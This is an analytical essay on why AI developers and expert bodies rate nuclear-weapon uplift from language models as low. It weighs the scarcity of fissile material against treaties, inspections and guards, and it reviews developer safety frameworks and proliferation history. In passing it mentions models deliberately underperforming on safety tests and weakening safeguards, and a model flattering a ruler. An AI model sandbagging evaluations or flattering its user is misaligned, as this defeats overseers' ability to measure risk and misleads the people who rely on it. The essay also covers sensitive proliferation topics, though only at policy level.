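# Why AI nuclear risk is rated low: scarce fissile material or working treaties and inspections

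## What a low nuclear rating means and what could justify it

Companies that build large AI models test whether a model could help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. These companies and most expert bodies usually rate the nuclear danger lower than the chemical or biological one. The rating reflects how much more likely a nuclear explosion becomes because people have access to a capable model, not how much harm the explosion would do.

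The difficulty of making the material for a nuclear explosive could keep that share small, and so could the treaties, inspections and guards that control the material. The material would be hard to make even if every agency disappeared, but the controls work only as long as states pay for them and obey them.

### Uplift and its baseline

AI's contribution is usually called uplift, meaning the added ability to cause harm that an actor gains from an AI model, compared with the tools the actor already had. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, measures uplift against "public tools alone", which in its experiment meant the internet and a search engine. The comparison matters because a chatbot that explains nuclear physics well adds little for someone who could have read the same explanation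 in a university textbook, even if the chatbot may look alarming by itself.

Their results show that a model can be knowledgeable without providing material uplift. Volunteers without specialist knowledge wrote attack plans with or without a model's help, and experts graded the plans without knowing which were model-assisted. In the nuclear part, which covered obtaining and moving material but not building a weapon, the experts rated 26% of the model-assisted plans as reflecting expert-level instruction or better. Gupta and colleagues still found no material uplift in the nuclear part or in biology. They confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Amazon then added safeguards to the model, and on a retest it no longer crossed the threshold.

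Assessors choose how much improvement counts as "material". Gupta and colleagues required a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when the model helped to write a plan from scratch and when it helped to improve an existing one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer for making "material uplift" its danger threshold without defining "material". Definitions of "uplift" also vary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that a paper from the RAND research institute uses the word for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next. Two bodies that both report low nuclear uplift may therefore have measured different things.

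The baseline of public tools also improves over time, because it includes any capable model that is free to download. Each new model can therefore be rated low for adding little to that baseline, even if successive models together let an actor do much more than a few years earlier.

### Material that someone has to make or take

In policy documents, fissile material means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. States have produced it by enriching uranium, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, and by reprocessing used reactor fuel, which separates out the plutonium. Both processes are steps in the fuel cycle, the industrial chain from uranium mining to used fuel. Both also have civilian purposes, so a plant does not prove that its owner wants a bomb. Specialists say a state has nuclear latency when it can make fissile material but has not decided to build a weapon.

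Without weapon-usable fissile material, no one can build a nuclear explosive, whatever else they know. *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group that has long worked on arms control, calls the shortage of this material "the main constraining factor for building nuclear weapons".

Unlike plutonium, a pathogen copies itself, so someone with the right skills can turn a small living sample into a large one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of the Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, starts from the premise that an untrained person in biology often lacks skill more than knowledge. An AI tutor might conceivably teach that skill, which is a large part of why AI developers worry about biology. The world's plutonium stocks all came from industrial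 plants, and even a well-tutored actor who wants some must either run such a plant or get the material from somebody who did. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, accordingly names access to material as the principal bottleneck, rather than "hazardous nuclear knowledge".

This argument is weaker when nuclear weapons are compared with chemical weapons. Chemical agents do not copy themselves either, so self-copying cannot fully explain why assessors rate nuclear risk below chemical risk.

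The large size of existing stocks also matters. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the independent experts of the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. The difficulty of producing this material is a real obstacle for a government starting from nothing. A thief only has to get past the protection around the building, because a state has already produced the material.

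### Treaties, inspectors and guards

The legal foundation is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* (2017) describes three pillars of the treaty: limiting the spread of weapons, encouraging disarmament and promoting peaceful uses of nuclear energy. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection. Nearly every country has joined. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and the treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). These five need not accept inspections but have volunteered some of their civilian sites for them, according to the Arms Control Association.

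The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations. It uses accounting, surveillance and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material does not go from civilian use into weapons. The IAEA compares a state's records with what its inspectors find on site, and it installs seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. Under a standard agreement, this work centres on what the state has declared. An optional agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access so they can also look for undeclared activity. Governments drew it up after the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had run an extensive secret programme which the inspectors had largely missed. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states remained in peaceful use, and all 75 had an Additional Protocol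 in force. For states with the standard agreement but no protocol, it could draw that conclusion about declared material at most. By June 2026, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna counted 140 states with both the standard agreement and the protocol.

Export controls require a company to get a government licence to export the machines, parts and materials that a fuel-cycle plant needs, and the government can refuse one. Smugglers have evaded such controls. The best-known case is the procurement network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan, and the Union of Concerned Scientists points to illicit transfers of enrichment technology from Pakistan to North Korea and Iran.

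Physical protection means the guards, locks, alarms and cyber defences that a state uses to prevent theft or sabotage. It is easy to confuse with safeguards, under which IAEA inspectors check whether a government has diverted material from its own reactor programme. The inspectors report any diversion they find, but they are unarmed and do not guard buildings. National authorities are responsible for stopping an armed gang or a dishonest employee from taking material. The IAEA advises on this work but has no legal power over how well those authorities do it. When governments negotiated the international convention on physical protection, they insisted that protection at home was a domestic matter, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation. A later amendment extended the convention to sabotage and to material in domestic use and storage, but it leaves each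 state responsible for its own protection and applies only to material in peaceful use.

The two systems overlap very little. By IPFM's count, international safeguards cover roughly 8 of the world's 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. About 1,100 tonnes are in weapons or available for them, in states that already have arsenals. No inspector checks that material, and no binding international standard governs its protection. Only the owner's security protects it from theft. The statement that "nuclear material is under inspection" is therefore broadly true of countries without nuclear weapons, but badly wrong about most of the world's weapon-usable uranium.

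### Physical barriers and institutional controls

A physical barrier is a difficulty set by nature and engineering. An institutional control is a restraint that people maintain, such as a treaty, an inspection, an export licence or a guarded store. A rough test is whether the obstacle would still hinder an actor if every treaty and agency disappeared. Separating two nearly identical isotopes would still be hard, but a seal on a container would be of little use because nobody would check it.

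Physical obstacles are not always easy to separate from the effects of treaties and other controls. Suppose a country fails for ten years to build an enrichment plant. Part of the failure may come from the engineering and part from foreign governments that refused to license the sale of components, and an outsider who sees only the failure will find it hard to tell how much each contributed. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, attribute the good record of detecting secret programmes since the Cold War to the difficulty of acquiring fissile material together with the visibility of large nuclear plants. The Frontier Model Forum likewise credits "inherent physical barriers and mature security frameworks" without indicating how much each contributes.

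### Four grounds for a low rating

An assessor might rate AI's nuclear risk low because fissile material is hard to make. On this view, an actor with better information would still lack the industrial plant, the workforce and the years needed to make it. The weakness in this reasoning is its assumption that AI helps only with information. If models came to do much of the engineering work, or to direct the people and machines that do it, assessors would need to reconsider this reason for a low rating.

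Or the assessor may think that institutions keep fissile material out of reach. The difficulty of enrichment then matters little, because a state that tried it in secret would run a high risk of discovery and a thief would face armed guards. This reason for a low rating is less durable than a physical barrier because it depends on politics and budgets, which can change.

The rating may also be low because the model adds little to what the public can already find, regardless of how scarce material is. The basic science has been in libraries for decades, and governments keep the rest secret. The Amazon result is roughly this kind of evidence, but it covers only one model and written plans that nobody carried out. A later model could fail the same test even if the treaties, inspectors and plants stayed the same.

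Finally, the rating may be low because nobody outside government can test the risk properly, since much of the information an evaluator would need is classified. OpenAI wrote that its nuclear assessment of its older o1 model was "limited by what we can test", and Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quotes Anthropic saying much the same. These limits make any estimate less certain but don't support a low one, so an assessor relying mainly on them would do better to write "unknown".

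The grounds can all be true at once, and most assessors probably rely on some mixture of them. How much weight an assessor gives each one determines what would count as bad news.

### Two assessors and one piece of news

Two people can write "low" in the nuclear row of a risk table for different reasons. An engineer may think that enrichment and reprocessing are beyond nearly everyone who might try them. A former inspector may think that quite a few governments could manage either, but hold back because they expect to be caught.

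Inspections in a country sometimes stop. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported in November 2026 that Iran had given the IAEA no access to its bombed nuclear facilities since the strikes of June 2025. When that happens, the former inspector has to revise the rating for that country because it depended on inspections, but the engineer does not, because the machines are as hard to build as before. Neither has learned anything new about theft by a terrorist group, because preventing that was never the inspectors' job.

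The risk from an AI model can change even when the model does not, because it also depends on how likely an actor is to obtain fissile material. Let *m* be that likelihood, and let *d* be the amount by which the model raises the chance of completing everything else once the actor has the material. The model then adds a risk of *m* × *d*. With invented numbers, if *m* is 1 in 1,000 and *d* is 10 percentage points, the model adds 1 chance in 10,000. If ending inspections raises *m* to 1 in 100, the same model adds 1 chance in 1,000, ten times as much. A test of the model alone would miss this increase because it measures only *d*.

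The calculation is too simple in at least two ways. An actor able to obtain the material is likely to be a state with its own scientists, so *d* may be small for that actor. A model might also raise *m* by helping with production, procurement or concealment, which worries Allison and Herzog.

The engineer's position may also be a little weaker than it looks. Production is difficult largely because it takes a long time, and a government can take longer and make more failed attempts when no inspector is due.

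## What AI developers and expert bodies give as their reasons

Until April 2025, OpenAI kept nuclear and biological weapons on the same list of tracked dangers. It then moved nuclear weapons to a lower-priority list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains why. It contains the rules the company uses to decide which dangerous abilities to test for before it releases a model.

OpenAI's main list, the Tracked Categories, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each category, High and Critical, and tests every major new model against them. A model needs working safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development if it reaches Critical. Nuclear and radiological abilities are now in the Research Categories, along with others such as a model's ability to underperform on purpose in a safety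 test. OpenAI studies these risks but sets no High or Critical threshold for them.

To go on the main list, a risk has to meet five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can trace a path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
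- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it from following.

OpenAI does not say which criterion nuclear risk fails. It is most likely measurability, and very unlikely to be severity. OpenAI describes only two kinds of Research Category: risks that it cannot yet measure rigorously, and abilities that do no direct harm but could weaken other safeguards. Nuclear weapons do direct harm, so the first kind fits better. OpenAI also writes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". If OpenAI moved nuclear risk to the Research Categories for that reason, the move does not imply that the danger is small.

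The rest of OpenAI's explanation combines several reasons. Basic information about weapon design is public, which suggests that a model adds little by repeating it. Governments classify the expertise needed to build a working weapon. OpenAI also cites "significant physical barriers to success", including fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. Two of these barriers are only partly physical, since access to fissile material depends partly on guards and OpenAI also lists equipment as something the law controls.

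OpenAI cites those legal controls to explain why people cannot fully study weapons development outside a classified setting, but does not add that they would also hinder someone trying to build a bomb. Its explanation does not mention treaties or inspections, which matter only through the way OpenAI defines the risk.

### A definition that depends on detection

A model has the nuclear ability that OpenAI worries about if it can enable or greatly speed up the development of, or access to, a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". On the plain reading, a model that took years off a government's secret programme would not qualify if a foreign intelligence service noticed the programme anyway. It might well qualify if it gave the same help in a country that inspectors could no longer enter.

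Anyone applying the definition therefore has to estimate how well the world detects nuclear programmes, which cannot be learned by testing the model. OpenAI does not specify who has to miss the activity, or for how long. The phrase could also mean, more narrowly, that the model itself must help with concealment, but the difficulty of hiding the activity would still depend on who is looking.

OpenAI attaches no such condition to biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches High there if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, whether or not the police would catch the novice first. The difference may be justified, because a nuclear programme is large and slow enough that detection could realistically stop it. Still, equally good help counts as dangerous more readily in biology. OpenAI's nuclear condition in effect adopts the former inspector's reason, although the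 document's stated reasons sound more like the engineer's.

For the biological threshold, OpenAI also compares the model with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, so several small steps in biology can together reach the threshold. Small steps in nuclear capability can't do this because there is no nuclear threshold.

### Doubt raises a biological rating but not a nuclear one

Developers publish a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) rates the model Critical for cyberattacks, High for biological and chemical weapons, and below High for speeding up AI research.

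The biological rating came mainly from four tests of laboratory know-how. In one, the model correctly answered 56% of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI had set the threshold at 31%, roughly the 80th-percentile score among virologists. The model passed three of the four thresholds, one only after OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers. OpenAI suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative and acknowledges that further laboratory studies could change the conclusion. It still treats the model as High as a precaution.

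OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, describes this caution as a wider practice. When the company could not rule out that a model had reached a new threshold, it treated the model as having reached it, even without direct evidence. Such doubt can raise a model's biological rating but not its nuclear rating, because OpenAI has set no nuclear threshold. Yet the doubt is probably greater in the nuclear case, where the company concedes that it cannot study the whole problem.

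This newer framework still has the gap. It covers smaller disasters, those causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and it puts all CBRN weapons in one category with three tiers. A model in the bottom tier offers little more than public information does, or gives minor help to experts. OpenAI wrote the upper tiers for biological and chemical threats, so evaluators have no description of what serious nuclear help would look like. The paragraph on nuclear weapons repeats the 2025 explanation almost word for word. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, it called the Preparedness Framework the continuing foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

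OpenAI has since begun to rewrite its safety rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the rewrite came after Astra approached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The categories were still the same when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November. The new ratings, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, cover the same three dangers, as do the capability headings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

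OpenAI can still report publicly on risks in its Research Categories, the lesser list that includes nuclear risk. In the system card for the earlier GPT-5.6, it gave updates on two of these categories, undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming in tests, but not on nuclear weapons. The company has promised to publish summaries of its research on all these categories "where feasible", though classification may often make that infeasible for nuclear work.

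### Accurate answers that were already on the web

Google tests its models for nuclear dangers and publishes a short account of the results. For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), experts wrote attack scenarios, divided them into stages and summarised what a person could learn about each stage from the internet alone. They then tried to get more information than that from the model.

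In the biological, chemical and radiological scenarios, the model mostly saved time. Its answers lacked the detail or the correct sequence of steps needed to act on them. Google calls the nuclear answers "generally accurate and actionable", but it still found minimal uplift in all four domains. Its reason in the nuclear case is that the answers showed "little novelty relative to the web".

That is the argument from public knowledge, standing alone. Strong new evidence about the difficulty of enrichment would do nothing to support it.

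Google's other evidence is not entirely consistent. In a separate test with prepared questions, the answers in every domain lacked the detail that a poorly or moderately equipped attacker would need. Outside testers, who examined radiological and nuclear risks together, also found the answers too incomplete and hard to act on to give significant uplift. They rated the potential for misuse "moderate" on a scale of minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic. Google describes this as consistent with its own results, but its own experts had called the nuclear answers actionable, and it does not explain the difference. Perhaps an expert questioning a model live gets more out of it than a fixed list of questions does, or perhaps the two groups meant different things by "actionable".

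The "moderate" rating covers both nuclear and radiological weapons. It may reflect radiological risk more than nuclear risk, since Amazon's study confirmed uplift for radiological weapons and none for nuclear ones. The published rating doesn't show how the testers would have graded nuclear risk by itself.

Google's threshold is closer to the *m* × *d* calculation than a plain test of helpfulness would be. A model reaches it by giving actors with low to medium resources uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the size of a disaster multiplied by its likelihood, so the likelihood that an actor obtains fissile material should count. In principle, if nuclear stores became less well guarded, Google's rating of a model should change even if the model stayed the same.

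It is hard to judge whether it would in practice. Google built its scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and the work of its own specialists, and calls its estimates highly uncertain. It does not describe any of the nuclear scenarios, so readers cannot tell what they assume about guards or inspectors. The threshold leaves out well-resourced actors such as states.

Google's results are hard to compare over time because the company changed its method. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an older model, set off Google's early warning for CBRN weapons, and the company at first could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. After further analysis, Google concluded that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the warning, but by then Google had revised its framework to focus more on expected harm and less on ability in isolation. The new approach may well be better, but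 because the methods differed, the two results do not show that the newer model is less capable of helping with such weapons.

The evidence on nuclear risk is also more limited. The multiple-choice results that Google shows are for biology and chemistry, and the one hands-on trial it drew on involved novices in a biology laboratory. A comparable nuclear trial is hard to imagine, so assessors have to infer from a model's answers alone what people would do with them.

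### What the Frontier Model Forum means by a barrier

The Frontier Model Forum credits "inherent physical barriers" and names access to material as the principal bottleneck. This seems to support the explanation that scarce fissile material keeps the risk low, but how the Forum reached its view makes that less clear. During 2025 it held workshops for specialists in AI and in nuclear security with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation. The participants deliberately left out weapons development because assessing it would have required classified information. They looked at theft of material and sabotage, mostly at civilian sites.

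Later in the same document, the Forum uses "physical and virtual barriers" to mean the security systems that protect critical infrastructure. If it uses "physical" the same way in both places, at least some of the barriers it calls physical are institutional controls. But the word "inherent" suggests obstacles in the nature of the material, and the Forum does not say which it means. Its workshops did not study how hard it is to enrich uranium, so its verdict is weak evidence for the engineer's view.

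The contrast between access and knowledge is also less sharp than the Forum's phrase suggests. Nuclear sites rely on several independent layers of protection, with the strictest reserved for the most sensitive material. The Forum notes that this works partly because outsiders know little about how any one site protects itself. The civilian nuclear industry has also published a good deal about its operations over the years, which was less risky when people had to request the documents and compile them by hand.

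The experts named three abilities that could "theoretically" weaken this protection: combining scattered public information, planning an attack, and deceiving staff. All three depend on gathering and using information, so a lack of knowledge about security could be part of what stops a thief, though a lack of knowledge about physics may not be. The Forum treats these findings as preliminary and expects AI to speed up familiar threats more than create new ones.

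Based on the access argument, the Forum suggests that it may make more sense to test and strengthen the security of nuclear sites than to concentrate on the abilities of AI models. This is reasonable if material is the bottleneck, but it is also convenient for an association of AI companies, since others would do much of the work. The Forum does, though, raise measures its members could take, such as removing some information from training data or filtering what users ask, and it admits that it is unsure which industry is best placed to act.

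AI's cyber ability matters more to nuclear security than it did when the Forum wrote in January 2026. The Forum's participants had stressed that misuse of AI against nuclear sites would resemble misuse against other critical infrastructure. Eight months later, OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's cyber rating, which is at the top of its scale, may therefore be its closest substitute for a nuclear security rating.

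Nuclear plants still have some protection from cyberattacks because they keep critical control systems separate from outside networks, and a cyberattack cannot physically remove plutonium. Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, also saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. But a reader who searches a system card only for the word "nuclear" would miss the model's cyber abilities, which the Forum's experts would probably ask about first.

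### Tests that only a government can run

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, handles the problem of classified knowledge differently, by having the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) do the testing. The NNSA is the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and its test results are not published. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports no tests for nuclear risk by the company itself.

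NNSA staff can recognise dangerous answers that an AI company's own experts might miss. This largely addresses OpenAI's complaint that nobody can fully study the subject without classified information. However, the public learns only that a test took place, not how the model performed. Anthropic may have good private grounds for confidence, but outsiders can't count them as evidence that the risk is either low or high.

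Anthropic and the NNSA have also built a classifier, a program that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. In preliminary tests it was right 96% of the time. That figure doesn't measure whether the model's answers would have helped anyone, because a classifier can be accurate even if the model it monitors can't provide dangerous help.

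Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, objected in WIRED that probing a model proves little if its developer never trained it on nuclear secrets. Such a model has no secrets to reveal, so the test does not show whether the testers asked the right questions or whether the same questions would expose a more dangerous model.

Khlaaf's objection is strong when an NNSA test finds nothing alarming, and such a result would need support from tests on more capable models. The objection has less force if the worry is that a model might piece together, from public science, something that governments keep secret. The model would not need secret training data to do that, and only people who already know the secret could tell that it had succeeded. An NNSA test that found such an answer would be very informative. The results are unpublished, so outsiders do not know whether the tests found one.

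### How many assessors actually report a low risk

Of these four developers, only Amazon and Google have published nuclear test results that amount to "low" risk, and neither company's results show a lower risk for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. Amazon found no material uplift in either field. Google found minimal uplift in both, with more usable answers on nuclear questions.

Anthropic's findings are not public, and OpenAI has no nuclear rating. OpenAI could not rate the risk "low" under its current framework, because it removed the "low" and "medium" levels in 2025, saying they had played no part in its actual decisions. The Forum does not rate the risk on a scale, but it says nuclear security benefits from barriers that biosecurity and cybersecurity lack.

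The common belief that developers rate nuclear risk lower than biological risk rests largely on where they put their effort. OpenAI tests each major model for biological dangers but has no equivalent routine for nuclear ones. A company might give nuclear testing lower priority because the danger is small, because it cannot run a useful test, or because it expects a government to do the testing. The published explanations include all three reasons.

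The comparison with chemical weapons is even weaker. OpenAI's category is called "Biological and Chemical", and a High rating appears to cover both. But the company considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it concentrates on biological tests and uses them as the indicator for the whole category. All the tests of laboratory skill behind Astra's High rating were about biology, so the rating was not established separately for chemical weapons. Self-copying could not explain why chemical weapons should rank above nuclear ones, but in OpenAI's case there may be little to explain, since the chemical rating rests mostly on biological evidence.

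## The case that fissile material is too hard to make, and whether AI changes that

OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum both mention physical barriers to nuclear weapons, but neither gives much evidence for them. Some of the best evidence is the spending record of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $30 billion in 2012 prices. About 80% of that went on plants for producing fissile material, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, got 4%.

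One enrichment plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee cost nearly seven times as much as Los Alamos. Nearly three quarters of the Manhattan Project's total cost went to building the system rather than running it, so the project spent most of its money before it had anything to show for it. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives an average of $5 billion, in 1996 prices, for each of the four bombs the project produced. A fifth would have cost far less because the factories already existed, but a country starting from nothing has to pay for them.

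The 80% figure calls for some caution, because the Americans were in a hurry and did not know which method would work, so they built several kinds of plant at once. The total is also less daunting than it sounds, at least for a large economy. By Brookings' figures, the project cost well under 1% of what the United States spent on the war, and less than a third of what it spent on tanks. Still, the accounts show that making fissile material was the biggest part of the job. Similarly, Wellerstein writes that Germany's wartime physicists were not very far behind in theory but never reached industrial production.

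In the 1960s the US government tested fairly directly whether design knowledge was the obstacle. In the Nth Country Experiment, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked two physicists fresh from their doctorates, later joined by a third, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. The work ran from spring 1964 to spring 1967, though the laboratory had planned for one year. The experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified American documents. In the project's own cost estimates, producing fissile material was the major expense.

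Nobody built anything, so the experiment is evidence only about design on paper. When an audience asked whether any three physicists could have done it, a senior Livermore designer suggested not, since these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. Still, if a few able people could get that far with the open literature of the 1960s, a chatbot that explains weapon physics would mostly save such people time on design, which was never the main obstacle.

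Producing fissile material takes much more than an explanation of how to do it. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Michael Dennis's article for a CIA journal, lists what a country needs besides the will, including processing plants, physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, computing power, money, and institutions able to manage a large construction project. A language model might replace some of the physics and computing, but it can't replace a plant, the uranium that feeds it, or specialised goods that require an export licence.

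Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, reach much the same view after a year of surveying and interviewing specialists for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Their heading for nuclear weapons is "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". They expect AI to make parts of a nuclear programme run better, but they note that it "cannot produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium" and don't think it reduces a programme's overall cost or risk by much.

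### The countries that built centrifuges anyway

R. Scott Kemp argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that many countries have managed to make at least the basic machinery for producing fissile material, which few should have done if production were so hard. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former adviser to the US State Department, studied the history of the gas centrifuge, the usual machine for enriching uranium. According to *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with Kemp from the same year, the research covered the histories of 21 centrifuge programmes and included conversations with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Kemp also drew on formerly secret studies by the American and British governments.

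Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries got centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", a level that many or most developing countries could arguably reach today. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, cites the same article in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, but writes that thirteen of the twenty states with enrichment plants built them without outside help. Either count is about two thirds.

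Most of these countries, including Italy and Sweden, developed centrifuges but never went on to build weapons. Kemp names only Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their political and bureaucratic institutions. For the rest, the technical barrier wore away during the 1970s and 1980s, as the machines needed stayed much the same while ordinary industrial technology caught up with them and then far surpassed them.

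This weakens the case for rating the risk low because enrichment is too hard, but it only partly supports rating it low because treaties and inspections work. Kemp argues that so many countries stopped mainly for political reasons. They faced no pressing threat, and they valued their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States more than a bomb. Governments did use the treaty to commit themselves, but not wanting a weapon is different from expecting to be caught making one, and risk tables seldom list it as a separate reason for a low rating.

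Going from a centrifuge that works in a workshop to a plant that runs long enough to produce material for a weapon is a large step. Most of the countries in Kemp's study never tried to take it, so their record can't show that they would have succeeded. Kemp also grants that export controls help keep high-performance centrifuges and other production methods from spreading. As Jenkins notes, a state that cannot buy the technology has to develop it and spend time fixing what goes wrong.

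The finding weakens the claim that a physical barrier protects everyone regardless of what AI can do. But a state that could build centrifuges in the 1980s with a small team and no AI would gain little from an AI model now. If Kemp is right about most countries, AI has little to add for them. It could help more with programs like the ones that went badly.

### Why determined governments have been slow

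In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans counts 17 governments that firmly decided to get a bomb, excluding those that only explored the idea. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, three succeeded (Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea), taking about 17 years on average. Hymans left Iran's outcome open, and Iran is still not among the nine states with nuclear weapons.

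Specialists had expected bombs to become easier to build. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that within ten or fifteen years even fairly unindustrialised countries would not find it difficult to produce one. The science did become easier to find and the equipment easier to buy, but projects still slowed down. They slowed even though most of the later countries had run a research reactor for years before they decided to build a weapon, while the first three to succeed had started when the field was new.

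Lack of money does not explain the failures well. Hymans points out in a later essay, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), that the countries that failed were on average considerably richer per head than those that succeeded. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and ended with tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Hymans does not give the NPT most of the credit for the slowdown either, because inspections and export bans were feeble until the early 1990s, and the slowdown was already well under way by then.

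Hymans, a political scientist, blames management when nuclear weapons programs struggle. He argues that scientists and engineers do this work well when they control how they do it and care about the result. Strong institutions make it hard for political leaders to interfere in technical decisions, so leaders mostly leave the experts alone. Where institutions are weak, a ruler can interfere at will, and the rulers who want the bomb most are likely to interfere most.

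Iraq is the obvious example of a badly run nuclear programme. Its scientists lost their early enthusiasm over years of distrustful and domineering treatment, and the programme came to depend on unreliable foreign suppliers. Late in the programme, Iraq tried to make a single bomb quickly from a small stock of highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied. That effort also made almost no progress, so having some material was not enough to rescue the programme.

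China looks like a counterexample because it was poor, isolated and ruled by Mao, yet it tested a bomb after nine years. Hymans attributes this to one man, General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project, shielded its experts from politics and finished three years ahead of schedule. Two years after the test, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent scientists from the parallel nuclear submarine project to work on farms.

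The 17-year average may be weak evidence of a slowdown, because it covers only three countries, and South Africa took 5 years while North Korea took 29. Some of the failures also had causes other than bad management. Israel bombed Syria's reactor site in 2007, and Iraq's project ended in a war. According to a review for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), the book's cases do illustrate the value of good management, but Hymans was seeking a far more ambitious general theory of why weapons projects succeed or fail.

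Kemp's and Hymans's findings seem to conflict because they counted different things. Kemp counted countries that developed a machine, many of them well-run and without a bomb project. Hymans counted governments that had decided to build a bomb. Since 1970, those have often been governments with an overbearing ruler, which pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often. The slow record may therefore reflect who has tried as much as how hard the task is, so it gives little assurance that a competent country would struggle if it decided to build a bomb.

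It also matters for AI, because Iraq did not lack good advice. Its scientists could have told Saddam Hussein what was going wrong, and a model giving the same advice would have been advising the same ruler. A model that tended to tell its user what he wanted to hear might even have made things worse. On the other hand, a ruler with a capable model would depend less on the goodwill of a large, demoralised staff. Nothing in the historical record settles which of these effects would matter more.

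### Skill that nobody has written down

A second shortage is of skilled staff. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains the usual distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, stored in a document and sent to someone else. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. The standard example is riding a bicycle, but a technician's sense that a machine sounds wrong is probably closer to what making fissile material requires.

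In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers, and concluded that unwritten skill is crucial to developing them. This skill can disappear. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would be, in an important though qualified sense, uninvented. A later government could build them again, but it would have to reinvent part of the work. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article published for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, they used this argument to reject the common saying that nobody can uninvent the bomb.

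The Nth Country Experiment conflicts less than it may seem to with the argument that building a weapon takes unwritten skill. Its participants were beginners with no weapons designers to learn from, but they only produced a design, and unwritten skill would begin to matter most at roughly that point.

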